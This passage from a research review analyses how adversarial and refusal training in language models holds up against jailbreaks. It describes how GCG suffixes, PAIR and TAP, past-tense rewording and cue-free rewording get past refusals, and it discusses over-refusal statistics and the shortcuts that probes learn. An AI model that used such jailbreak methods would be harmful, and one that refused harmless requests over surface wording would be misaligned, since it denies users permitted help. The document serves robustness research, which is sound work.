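R2D2 resists every attack in the test that adds a suffix found by search. Against the six suffix attacks other than standard GCG, its ASR is between 0% and 5.5%, while Zephyr's is always above 60%. R2D2's ASR is closest to Zephyr's against TAP (5.7 points lower), PAP (8.6) and PAIR (10.8), although Zephyr's ASR against PAP was already low. Mazeika and colleagues single out PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot as unlike the training attack, and they suggest training on several diverse attacks based on these results.

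The comparison with Zephyr overstates R2D2's gains on unseen attacks. Zephyr answers about two-thirds of plain harmful requests, so some of the difference comes from teaching the model to refuse at all. For example, each human jailbreak template contains the harmful request word for word, and R2D2's ASR on these jailbreaks (13.6%) is almost the same as on the plain requests (14.2%). The personas in the templates don't get past R2D2, so it can't be relying on jumbled text alone. But a model that had only learned to spot the usual wording of harmful requests would also resist these jailbreaks.

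PAIR, TAP and PAP do change the wording, and R2D2's ASR is higher under all three than on plain requests. Searching for prompts that work against R2D2 explains only a little of this increase, since the transferred TAP prompts were written with feedback from GPT-4 and still succeed 54.3% of the time. R2D2 behaves much like the combined rule in the worked example, which refuses prompts that are jumbled or plainly harmful and misses other harmful prompts.

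HarmBench's 100 contextual requests, each of which pairs a passage of background text with a harmful request about it, provide a sharper test. R2D2 answers 48% of them when they are plain, but none when a transferred GCG suffix is attached. Even suffixes optimized against R2D2 succeed only 21% of the time. If the model judged these requests by intent alone, adding a suffix should not make it answer fewer of them. Zephyr answers 86% of the requests without suffixes and 82.3% with the transferred ones, so the suffixes do not simply make the requests unreadable.

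This is the strongest sign of an artifact shortcut in the HarmBench results, but it has two weaknesses. Human templates also lower R2D2's ASR on contextual requests, to 36.2%, so jumbled text isn't the only unusual framing that has this effect. A low ASR can also come from incoherent answers as well as refusals.

Llama 2 7B Chat has nearly the opposite profile. PAIR and TAP each succeed against it only 9.3% of the time, but GCG succeeds far more often than it does against R2D2. Llama 2's developers used several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people look for prompts that make the model misbehave. The variety of these attacks may have prepared the model better for reworded requests, but general caution could also explain part of the difference, since the 70B version refused many safe XSTest prompts. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 6.5 for Mistral's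 own chat model. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, so researchers need to check that separately for each R2D2 checkpoint.

### Changing the tense

Much milder rewording can also get past refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model turn 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard test set, into questions about the past. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 rewordings allowed per request drew a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, ASR rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B, and from 23% to 98% on R2D2. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the numbers don't carry over to current ones.

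The R2D2 figure should be discounted somewhat. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, measured a rise from 21% to 56%, so many of the answers that GPT-4 counted as harmful must have been borderline. Twenty attempts also give a model more chances to fail than one direct request. This matters less for GPT-4o, because a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. R2D2 answered almost a quarter of the direct requests, so repetition may account for more of its increase.

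Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment in the future tense. With GPT-4 as the judge, every model's ASR was lower than in the past tense, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 53% to 5%. They suggest that models may treat questions about history as harmless, or that the training data contains more harmful requests about the future. R2D2's ASR fell only slightly, to 94%, and with the Llama judge it was higher in the future tense (65%) than in the past tense (56%). R2D2's weakness therefore seems to have little to do with history in particular. Like the PAIR and TAP results, this suggests that its refusals depend on how the request is worded.

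A past-tense question contains no jumbled text, so a model that detects attacks by their high perplexity would be expected to miss it. But models with other kinds of refusal training fail in the same way, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. The rewording may also change the intent. "How did people make this?" is partly a question about history, and a general answer may be harmless. The attack worked best on requests for generic knowledge and poorly on highly specific ones, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

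Attack success also varied by topic. For most models, attacks nearly always worked on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and worked consistently less often on harassment, disinformation and adult content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. If they are right, some of the correct refusals in this test came from the same sensitivity to vocabulary that causes over-refusal on XSTest.

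They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals to 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests. They then tested it on the other 50. The training data also included ordinary conversations in varying proportions.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense ASR (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
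| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix also worked on new harmful requests in the past tense. The 2% mix caused few refusals of harmless requests, but the mixes that nearly eliminated the attack made the model refuse at least 22% of harmless requests on similar topics. The model may have learned to recognize harmful requests despite the tense, or it may have learned to refuse past-tense questions about alarming subjects. Testing it on harmless questions about the history of those subjects would help distinguish between these explanations.

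### Later defences and generated prompts

More recent methods do better on PAIR, but *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarially trained models as still vulnerable to past-tense and translated requests. The paper relies on older work for this and doesn't test either kind of rewording. For the past tense it cites Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose only model trained against GCG was R2D2, and for translation it cites a 2023 study of GPT-4.

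Hu and colleagues tested prompts from a diffusion language model, a text generator that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, it produces prompts that could plausibly have preceded it. They used 100 JailbreakBench requests and compared four existing defences on Llama 3 8B. One of these defences, MixAT, trains on both attack prompts and perturbed embeddings, and the version they tested includes GCG suffixes.

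| Training of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Plain request, 1,000 samples | Generated prompts | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 39% | 30% | 33% | 98% | 66% |
| Embedding-space | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent (hidden-layer) | 9% | 15% | 1% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 13% | 92% | 67% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 1% | 77% | 46% |

An attack with the generated prompts counts as a success if any one of the 1,024 works, so high success rates are easier to reach than under PAIR. But plain requests also get 1,000 tries, and three of the four defences almost never fail against them, so repetition alone doesn't explain an ASR of 77% to 94%. The pattern also held on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, where the generated prompts had an ASR of 92% against embedding-space training and 75% against MixAT. Hu and colleagues attribute these failures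 to narrow coverage of natural language in the training data, and their remedy is to train on generated prompts as well.

Some of these successes may not be failures to recognise harm. Hu and colleagues treat prompts as triggers for harmful output and don't require them to keep the meaning of the original request. Some of the generated prompts may ask for something milder, or only hint at the harmful task. A model that identified intent perfectly could still accept such a prompt and then produce a harmful answer. Using these results as evidence about recognition would require checking what the successful prompts ask for.

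*MixAT* (2025) reports more optimistic results for the method, with robustness that generalises to a wide range of attacks. On Zephyr 7B, MixAT lowered the ASR of BEAST, which was not used in its training, from 87.5% to zero. Both results can be correct because they come from different attacks, but a claim of general robustness depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. Li and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, reported that defences from 2024 were also weak against people who spread an attack over several turns of conversation.

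The best evidence for broad transfer comes from a different kind of defence. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which attention heads to rescale so that a model rejects jailbreaks. In one experiment, the harmful training examples were all of a single kind:

| Harmful examples in training | Average attack rejection | Harmless prompts passed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
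| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

The first row is the most informative because the method trained only on plain requests, which contain no suffixes or templates. It can't have learned to detect either, but it still rejected attacks that use them. Blanket refusal is also an unlikely explanation, since the model still accepts more than 98% of ordinary harmless prompts. Training on GCG suffixes alone did not visibly weaken this method, although it gave R2D2 very uneven results across attacks. This may be because rescaling existing heads leaves less room to learn a new suffix detector than retraining the whole model does. The rejection rates are averages over attacks, though, so an average of 97% could still hide a low rate on one family of attacks.

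### How much depends on the checkpoint

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a failure in one trained model is a property of the method that produced it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested a similar assumption for ordinary safety training. They took 25 data recipes (different selections of pretraining text) and pretrained three models on each, using a different random seed for each run. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters.

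Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, which gave a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models. With only 20 samples per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the researchers divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. For example, an observed correlation of 0.76 between models that each have a reliability of 0.95 becomes 0.76/0.95 = 0.80.

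| What differs between the two models | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety training only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, with the same data recipe | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training left the model's weaknesses almost unchanged. Repeating pretraining changed them much more, and changing the data recipe as well had a much smaller additional effect. When Chang and colleagues reran pretraining twice from one of the original seeds, the new models' weaknesses correlated at only 0.844 with the original's and with each other's, so the seed wasn't the main cause. Small hardware-level differences during training were enough to produce a model with partly different weaknesses.

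Rankings of attacks also shifted. The same template, out of 91 jailbreak templates, was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs when only the safety training had been repeated, but in 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs. Across pretraining runs with the same data, a lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reversed 25.3% of the time, and a lead above 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time.

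The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. It explained an estimated 49% of the variation between models in average non-refusal, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. These estimates are very uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

R2D2 and Zephyr both come from Mistral 7B, so comparing them holds the pretraining run fixed. R2D2's ASR is 55 points higher under TAP than under GCG, a gap that is unlikely to be a quirk of one run. These figures also average over 400 requests, while Chang and colleagues measured each template on only 5 to 24 prompts. The smaller difference between PAIR at 48.0% and stochastic few-shot at 43.5% could be a quirk of one run, so it doesn't show that GCG training protects better against one than the other.

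The defences in Hu and colleagues' table also share a base model, but the Qwen results make it less likely that their shared weakness is specific to Llama. Applying each method to several pretraining runs would still be worthwhile before attributing a particular weak spot to the method.

Chang and colleagues' results may not transfer directly to adversarial training, which none of their models received. If adversarial training taught every model the same shortcut, for instance, the models' failures could become more alike. The models are also small, and the automatic judge often missed refusals. An audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. However, two of the researchers labeled four models' outputs by hand and found the same kind of difference between pretraining runs, so judge error alone doesn't explain it.

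### Knowing what was held out

Testers can only be sure an attack is held out if they know what the model was trained on. Chang and colleagues could remove test prompts that overlapped with their safety data because that data is public, but outside researchers can't do this for most commercial models. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried GCG suffixes built on Vicuna, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against the newer GPT-4o. They attribute the drop to developers patching a known attack, which is plausible, but better recognition of harmful intent would produce the same numbers. A low attack success rate in a laboratory's system card, its published account of a model's safety tests, is ambiguous in the same way unless the card also lists the attack families used in training.

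Even with full disclosure, a failure on a new attack doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or recognized it and answered anyway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw signs of the second in OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer. The past-tense attack succeeded against o1-preview 78% of the time. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, and the model often went on to answer because the question was about history. R2D2 doesn't write out its reasoning, so its 60.8% ASR under TAP could come from either failure.

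A lower attack success rate (ASR) is also ambiguous. In Hu and colleagues' tests, embedding-space training lowered PAIR's ASR on Llama 3 8B from 30% to 13%, but it also lowered compliance on XSTest from 66% to 46%. The model may have become better at recognizing reworded harmful requests, but at least part of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to refuse. Testing the model on PAIR-style rewordings of harmless requests before and after training would show how much.

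## Experiments that separate the attack's traces from the harm

In most tests of adversarial training, every disguised prompt is also harmful, so a refusal could be a response to the disguise or the harm. A few experiments change one and hold the other fixed, and the simplest uses a colour in place of harm.

### A forbidden word in place of harm

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan call an answer unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise, so a program can check answers without error. They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, on 17 topics, such as which basketball team wears purple. The defence success rate is the share of questions that a model answers without using the word. They started from three seven-billion-parameter models: Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and Llama-IT, their name for an instruction-tuned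 Llama. Without a defence, the models avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of 285 test questions.

The main defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was the one without "purple". After DPO, all three models avoided the word on every test question. When asked what colour red and blue make, for example, Llama-IT replied that the result is intermediate between the two. The researchers then ran GCG on ten training questions to find suffixes that made an answer begin with "Purple". With those suffixes attached, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

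For adversarial training, Kim and colleagues attached suffixes from a small fixed set (10 according to the main text, 20 according to the appendix) to half of the training questions and applied DPO again. Defence success was then 100% on suffixes that had not appeared in training. But those suffixes came from the same search against the same earlier models, so the result was weak evidence that the models would resist suffixes from a new search. When the researchers searched for new suffixes against the adversarially trained models, defence success fell to 8.7% for Llama-IT and to zero for Vicuna. It fell to 7.7% for Llama 2 Chat, but only when the attack omitted the usual chat formatting.

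The appendix adds a translation test. The researchers put the questions into French and counted answers that avoided "violet", the French word for purple.

| Model | French, no defence | French, after DPO | French, after adversarial training | English, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 17.5% | 98.2% | 68.1% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 23.9% | 99.6% | 24.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 36.5% | 98.6% | 73.3% | 100% |

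Training on plain English questions carried over almost completely to French but failed when suffixes were added. Training that included suffixes worked against suffixes but carried over poorly to French. Vicuna showed this most strongly. After adversarial training, its French score was within a point of the undefended model's, while its English score barely changed. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on one attack may reduce robustness to other changes, even when half of the training prompts are plain.

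The drop is real, but I would not put all of it down to the suffixes.

The researchers chose their DPO models partly for high French scores, but chose the adversarially trained ones only by their scores on English and suffixed questions. The two groups also differ in β, a DPO setting that controls how strongly training holds a model to a reference model's behaviour. In tuning runs without suffixes, Vicuna's French score fell from 99.3% at β = 1 to 62.6% at β = 10, while its English score stayed at 100%. The adversarial training used β = 30. For Llama 2 Chat, a run at β = 3 without suffixes scored 74.4% in French, about the same as the adversarially trained model, so β alone could explain that model's drop. Comparison with a run at β = 30 without suffixes would show how much of the drop in French scores the suffixes cause.

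The tuning runs also raise doubt about whether adversarial training continued from the DPO models, as Kim and colleagues describe. Those models scored 100% on plain English questions, yet at the lowest learning rate and with β at 3 or more, Llama-IT ended at 35% or less on both plain and suffixed questions. Such gentle training should not have lowered a perfect score that far. If the runs began from undefended weights instead, Vicuna had no earlier protection to lose, and its 24.6% means that the protection it gained from adversarial training never spread to French.

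The toy definition removes disputes over whether a reworded request is still harmful, along with the judge's errors, but it also removes intent. Asking about a basketball team's colours is harmless, and a model succeeds by leaving one word out of its answer, so it never has to recognise what the user wants. The model also starts with no concept of purple as dangerous, whereas a chat model has usually had some training on real harms. Because every question contains the forbidden word, a model can use the word itself as a cue. The French test departs from the definition, since an answer containing "violet" complies with the original rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a defence can look perfect on one batch of suffixes and fail on the next, but weaker evidence about how models represent harm.

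### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Kim and colleagues discarded models that had plainly broken down but did not otherwise measure usefulness, so their results don't show how the suffixes would affect answers to questions unrelated to purple. Tests on harmless requests come closer to showing this, and R2D2 does badly on them. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) noticed that earlier evaluations had applied the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. Real users can't switch the template off. With it on, R2D2 often refused harmless inputs. It refused 308 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Zephyr refused none.

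Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, both to the safety objective and to the grammar of the harmful training set. To test for it, they wrote 40 harmless queries in the style of HarmBench's requests, such as "Tell me a story". These queries contain no suffix or alarming word, so a model that refuses them could be reacting to the short imperative form that harmful training requests share, or could be generally inclined to refuse. Rephrasing the queries as questions would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers were also promoting a rival method, embedding-space training, which they found caused far fewer refusals than R2D2. Hu and colleagues' later XSTest results suggest that embedding-space training has the same problem in a milder form.

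Circuit breaking is a clearer case because its training needs no attack prompts. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short investigation posted days after the method's developers released their models, measured refusals on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that sound as if a model should refuse them. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% with circuit breaking.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues found almost no change on XSTest after circuit breaking, probably because the method's training data included XSTest's prompts but not OR-Bench's.

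OR-Bench selects for prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so the 38.5% does not mean that the model refuses more than a third of ordinary users. An attack-artifact shortcut can't explain these refusals, because the prompts contain no artifacts. The model may have become more sensitive to dangerous topics and words, or it may have lowered its threshold for refusing. Either change would also reduce ASR, so it may account for some of the method's robustness. The same post found that the defence was moderately vulnerable when the attacker searched for a different opening to the harmful answer instead of using the original evaluation's stock "Sure, here". An attack guided by the model's internal activations broke the defence easily, even with fluent prompts.

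### Harmless requests in disguise

OR-Bench changes the topic of requests without disguising them, but other datasets include disguised harmless requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set with all four combinations of plain or disguised and harmful or harmless requests. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B wrote the disguised harmless prompts by applying tactics sampled from real users' jailbreaks to harmless requests. The training set includes these prompts because training on disguised harmful requests alone may cause over-refusal. This is the same remedy as in the worked example of crossed prompts, except that the disguises are personas and fictional framings instead of suffixes.

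*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four answers to each disguised harmless prompt from an eight-billion-parameter model, and 17.5% of the answers were refusals. The model refused about 9% of the prompts all four times. If every answer had carried an independent 17.5% chance of refusal, it would have done so for only 0.175⁴, or about 0.1%, of the prompts. The refusals are therefore concentrated, and about half of them come from prompts that the model refused every time. Something in those prompts triggers the refusals. It could be a persona or phrase that the model associates with jailbreaks, or a sensitive topic underneath. Separating the two would require testing the same requests without their disguises.

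One training experiment suggests that models can learn to refuse requests because of their disguise. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) applies role-play, translation and similar wrappers to harmless training requests as well as harmful ones, because wrappers that appear only on harmful requests may become shortcuts for refusal. One version of the method raised a Qwen model's average safety score from 22.1% to 46.7% and cut its refusals on OR-Bench from 25.7% to 17.4%. A general increase in refusals can't explain both improvements. Other defences that the researchers reproduced improved safety only by making models refuse more harmless prompts. However, the version that produced these gains also trains the model to make the same decision across wrappers, which may account for some of the improvement. OR-Bench's prompts are also undisguised, so the drop in refusals doesn't directly show how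 the model treats disguised harmless requests.

### The missing test with nonsense suffixes

The most direct test of the perplexity shortcut is to give an adversarially trained model a harmless request with a nonsense suffix attached. None of these experiments does this, and no other published experiment seems to. The nearest evidence is that R2D2's attack success rate on HarmBench's contextual requests fell when Mazeika and colleagues attached transferred suffixes. Those requests were harmful, so refusing them was correct whether the model recognized the harm or reacted to the suffix.

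The choice of suffix would matter because GCG searches for suffixes that push a model towards compliance, which could hide a tendency to refuse jumbled text. Random tokens are just as jumbled but don't push the model towards compliance. Arditi and colleagues used random suffixes, but only on harmful requests and on a model without adversarial training, so their result can't show whether random tokens would raise the refusal signal on a harmless request.

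R2D2 and Zephyr would make a natural pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R2D2 refuses 10% of plain harmless requests and 70% of the same requests with random suffixes, while Zephyr refuses 2% and 7%. The suffixes raise the refusal rate by 60 percentage points for R2D2 and 5 for Zephyr. The 55-point difference is the part of the increase associated with R2D2's training, after accounting for general caution and ordinary confusion at gibberish. A difference near zero would be strong evidence against the perplexity shortcut as an explanation of R2D2's behavior. The experiment only requires counting refusals, without searching for attacks or judging harmful content.

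### Harmful requests without the alarming words

The opposite manipulation keeps the harm and removes the words that usually signal it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, studied the vocabulary of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench. They found that both rely heavily on what they call triggering cues, words and phrases with openly negative or sensitive connotations. Few people trying to hide their intent would use such language. Some cues, such as "steal", carry the connotation by themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught", acquire it from context.

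When the researchers rewrote the requests without these cues, aiming to preserve the malicious intent and all relevant details, the models refused far less often. Averaged over ten models, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the rewritten ones. On HarmBench it went up from 10.55% to 79.10%, and on StrongREJECT, which they had not used in designing the rewriting, from 3.54% to 88.06%. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer systems have since replaced.

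It is hard to remove every alarming word from a request without making what it appears to ask for milder, and a model that recognizes intent well might answer the milder version. The scoring partly guards against this, because a reply counted only if a language model judged it both unsafe and practical. The result still depends on the researchers' claim that the rewriting preserved the intent, and the Purple Problem was designed to avoid that kind of dispute.

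If the claim holds, the models were relying in large part on topic words as a shortcut. An attack-artifact shortcut depends on something the attacker adds, such as a jumbled suffix, whereas words like "steal" were already in the plain request. A model could therefore learn to rely on them in ordinary safety training, without ever seeing a jailbreak. The XSTest results show the same dependence in models that refuse safe requests containing such words.

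Adversarial training may do little to reduce a model's reliance on alarming words, since suffix attacks and perturbed embeddings leave those words in place. Repetition in the data may strengthen that reliance. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench is less repetitive. At the same threshold, 16% of its requests had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in the mathematics sample. A low ASR on plain AdvBench requests can therefore reflect success on a few stock phrasings counted many times. Failure on these rewritten requests is not evidence about how a model handles suffixes, because a model could ignore jumbled text completely and still depend on vocabulary.

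### Broad protection from a single kind of prompt

*AttentionSwitch* provides the best evidence against the idea that narrow training data must produce a narrow rule. Its average rejection rates, 96% to 98% whichever single kind of harmful prompt it trained on, do not hide a large weak spot. Averaged over the five models, the rates for separate attacks are:

| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR |
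|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Plain requests only | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| GCG suffixes only | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% |

A suffix shortcut does not easily explain the last row. If training on GCG suffixes had taught the method only to detect jumbled text, rejection of PAIR's readable prompts should have stayed near 48.9%. The method's lowest rejection rate for any combination of model, attack and training set was 83.4%, for DeepSeek 7B against PAIR after training on suffixes alone. Over-refusal on XSTest averaged 8.6% without a defence and between 10% and 11.5% with one, an increase too small for blanket refusal to explain the gains.

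How the method works helps to explain why so little data goes so far. It leaves all the model's weights frozen and picks about 20% of the attention heads. For each of these it learns a rule that multiplies the head's output by

α = exp( λ · tanh(z) ),

where z is a weighted sum, plus a constant, of the entries in the head's query, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to. With λ = log 5, the factor lies between 0.2 and 5. It can turn a head's output down or up, but it can't change the output's direction. The method applies the factors only while the model reads the prompt, and it learns roughly ten thousand numbers in total, from 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples.

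This kind of scaling can't make a head compute something new, so it has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, across such different disguises, using information that the model's queries and head outputs already carry. Most likely, the chat models already had features related to harm that persist across many disguises, but used them poorly for refusals. Separate training runs also shared about 74% of their selected heads, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so the method seems to find much the same parts of the model each time.

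After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixed set of the same size, with 15 harmful examples drawn from all three families, models rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost the same as AttentionSwitch's 96.6%. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 97.7% for AttentionSwitch, a difference that rejection rates alone would not show.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who adapts. When the defense was trained only on plain requests, the average rejection rate fell to 88.9% when GCG searched against the defended model and 81.5% when PAIR did. These rates are still well above those of the undefended models, but an attacker can evidently manipulate the features the method relies on.

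The AttentionSwitch results also don't show what R2D2 learned. AttentionSwitch starts from chat models that already rejected 71% of the attacks on average, while R2D2 starts from a base model without safety training and changes its weights. A model with fewer existing harm features and more freedom to build new ones may well end up with a suffix detector. Each z in AttentionSwitch is in effect a small classifier, and classifiers trained on attack data can pick up cues such as jumbled text. Even the version trained only on GCG suffixes could therefore have learned to react to jumbled text as well as harm, and XSTest would not reveal this.

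## What probes and safety classifiers learn from attack data

Shortcut learning is easy to study in linear probes because they have only a few thousand weights and researchers choose all of their training data. Many claims about attacked models also rest on probes, such as that a harmfulness direction exists or that activations predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. If a probe labelled "harm" mostly responds to phrasing, those claims contain the same error.

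### Near-perfect scores without detecting harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and its input was the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested it on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. Accuracy was above 98% in every case.

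Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful sets, and tested them on datasets the probes had not seen. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on AdvBench and HarmBench, which are harmful, but by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which is harmless. The paper summarises the result as a drop of 15 to 99 points, which does not show this difference.

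A misplaced threshold could produce this pattern. If unfamiliar prompts all score lower than familiar ones, the probe will call nearly all of them harmless, even if it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful prompts, did worse than that in six of the seven models, flagging a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts. The probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench ones. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and Alpaca mostly contain commands, so the probes may have learned to tell questions from commands.

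A naive Bayes classifier trained only on counts of words and short phrases, with no access to activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the original dataset pairs, and mostly above 95%. The harmful and harmless sets evidently differ so much in wording that a classifier can score high without recognizing harm. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

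The next experiment kept the form of the harmful requests and took out the harm. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content with something innocent while preserving grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make "a bread". A probe that detects harm should pass these cleaned prompts. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, which left the innocent content alone and changed the phrasing. For probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set, the false alarms mostly disappeared:

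| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% flagged | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Phrasing was therefore enough to trigger most of the false alarms. Content also had some influence, since removing the harm stopped the probes from flagging between a fifth and a third of the prompts. The experiment would be stronger with paraphrases of the original harmful requests. If the probes had failed to flag those, that would show that detection depended on the original phrasing. Some of the cleaned prompts are also in odd English, which paraphrasing would have corrected while also changing the form.

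Wang and colleagues tested for trigger words separately, on XSTest's safe prompts. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Changing the probe made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also scored 99% on familiar data and only about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine its tokens, reached 94% to 98% on familiar data and 23% to 33% on AdvBench. The high scores at such an early layer further suggest that surface features were enough to classify the familiar data. Base models, which have had no instruction or safety training, performed much like chat models, so safety training did not cause or fix the problem.

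The researchers asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. But the test covered four plain datasets and left out the cleaned prompts and XSTest, so a model that reacted to alarming words would have scored just as well. Still, a probe trained on data with an easy shortcut can fail even when the activations contain a better signal, so its failure is not evidence that the model lacks that signal.

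### Telling a harm detector from a topic detector

Unlike accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. If three harmful prompts score 7, 5 and 3, and three harmless ones score 6, 2 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

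Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, audited two linear probes in Vicuna 7B, one in a middle layer and one in an early layer. They used AUROC to measure how well each probe separated harmful from harmless requests in the same benchmark, and how well it separated two collections of harmless prompts.

| Comparison | Middle layer | Early layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless requests | 0.933 | 0.643 |
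| One harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |

A probe that detects only harm should score about 0.5 in the second row, because both sets of prompts there are innocent. The early-layer probe scored 0.866, so it separated them much better than it separated innocent prompts from harmful ones.

Its 0.643 on harm may not reflect harm either. Suppose a probe scores every prompt about chemistry 1 and every other prompt 0, and that 40% of a benchmark's harmful requests mention chemistry, compared with 20% of its harmless ones. A random harmful prompt then scores higher than a random harmless one with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the two tie with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. AUROC counts ties as half, so the probe gets 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60 with no information about harm beyond a difference in topic. It would also perfectly separate harmless chemistry questions from harmless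 prompts on other topics.

AUROC is compressed near 1, so it helps to convert it into a distance. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the gap between the group means, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the early-layer probe, the gap is 0.52 for harm and 1.57 between the harmless collections, three times as large. For the middle-layer probe, it is 2.12 for harm and 1.15 between the collections. The better probe does detect something related to harm, but it also responds to the source of a prompt at more than half that strength. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the early-layer probe substantially a topic detector. "Corpus detector" may be more accurate, since collections of prompts also differ in length and style.

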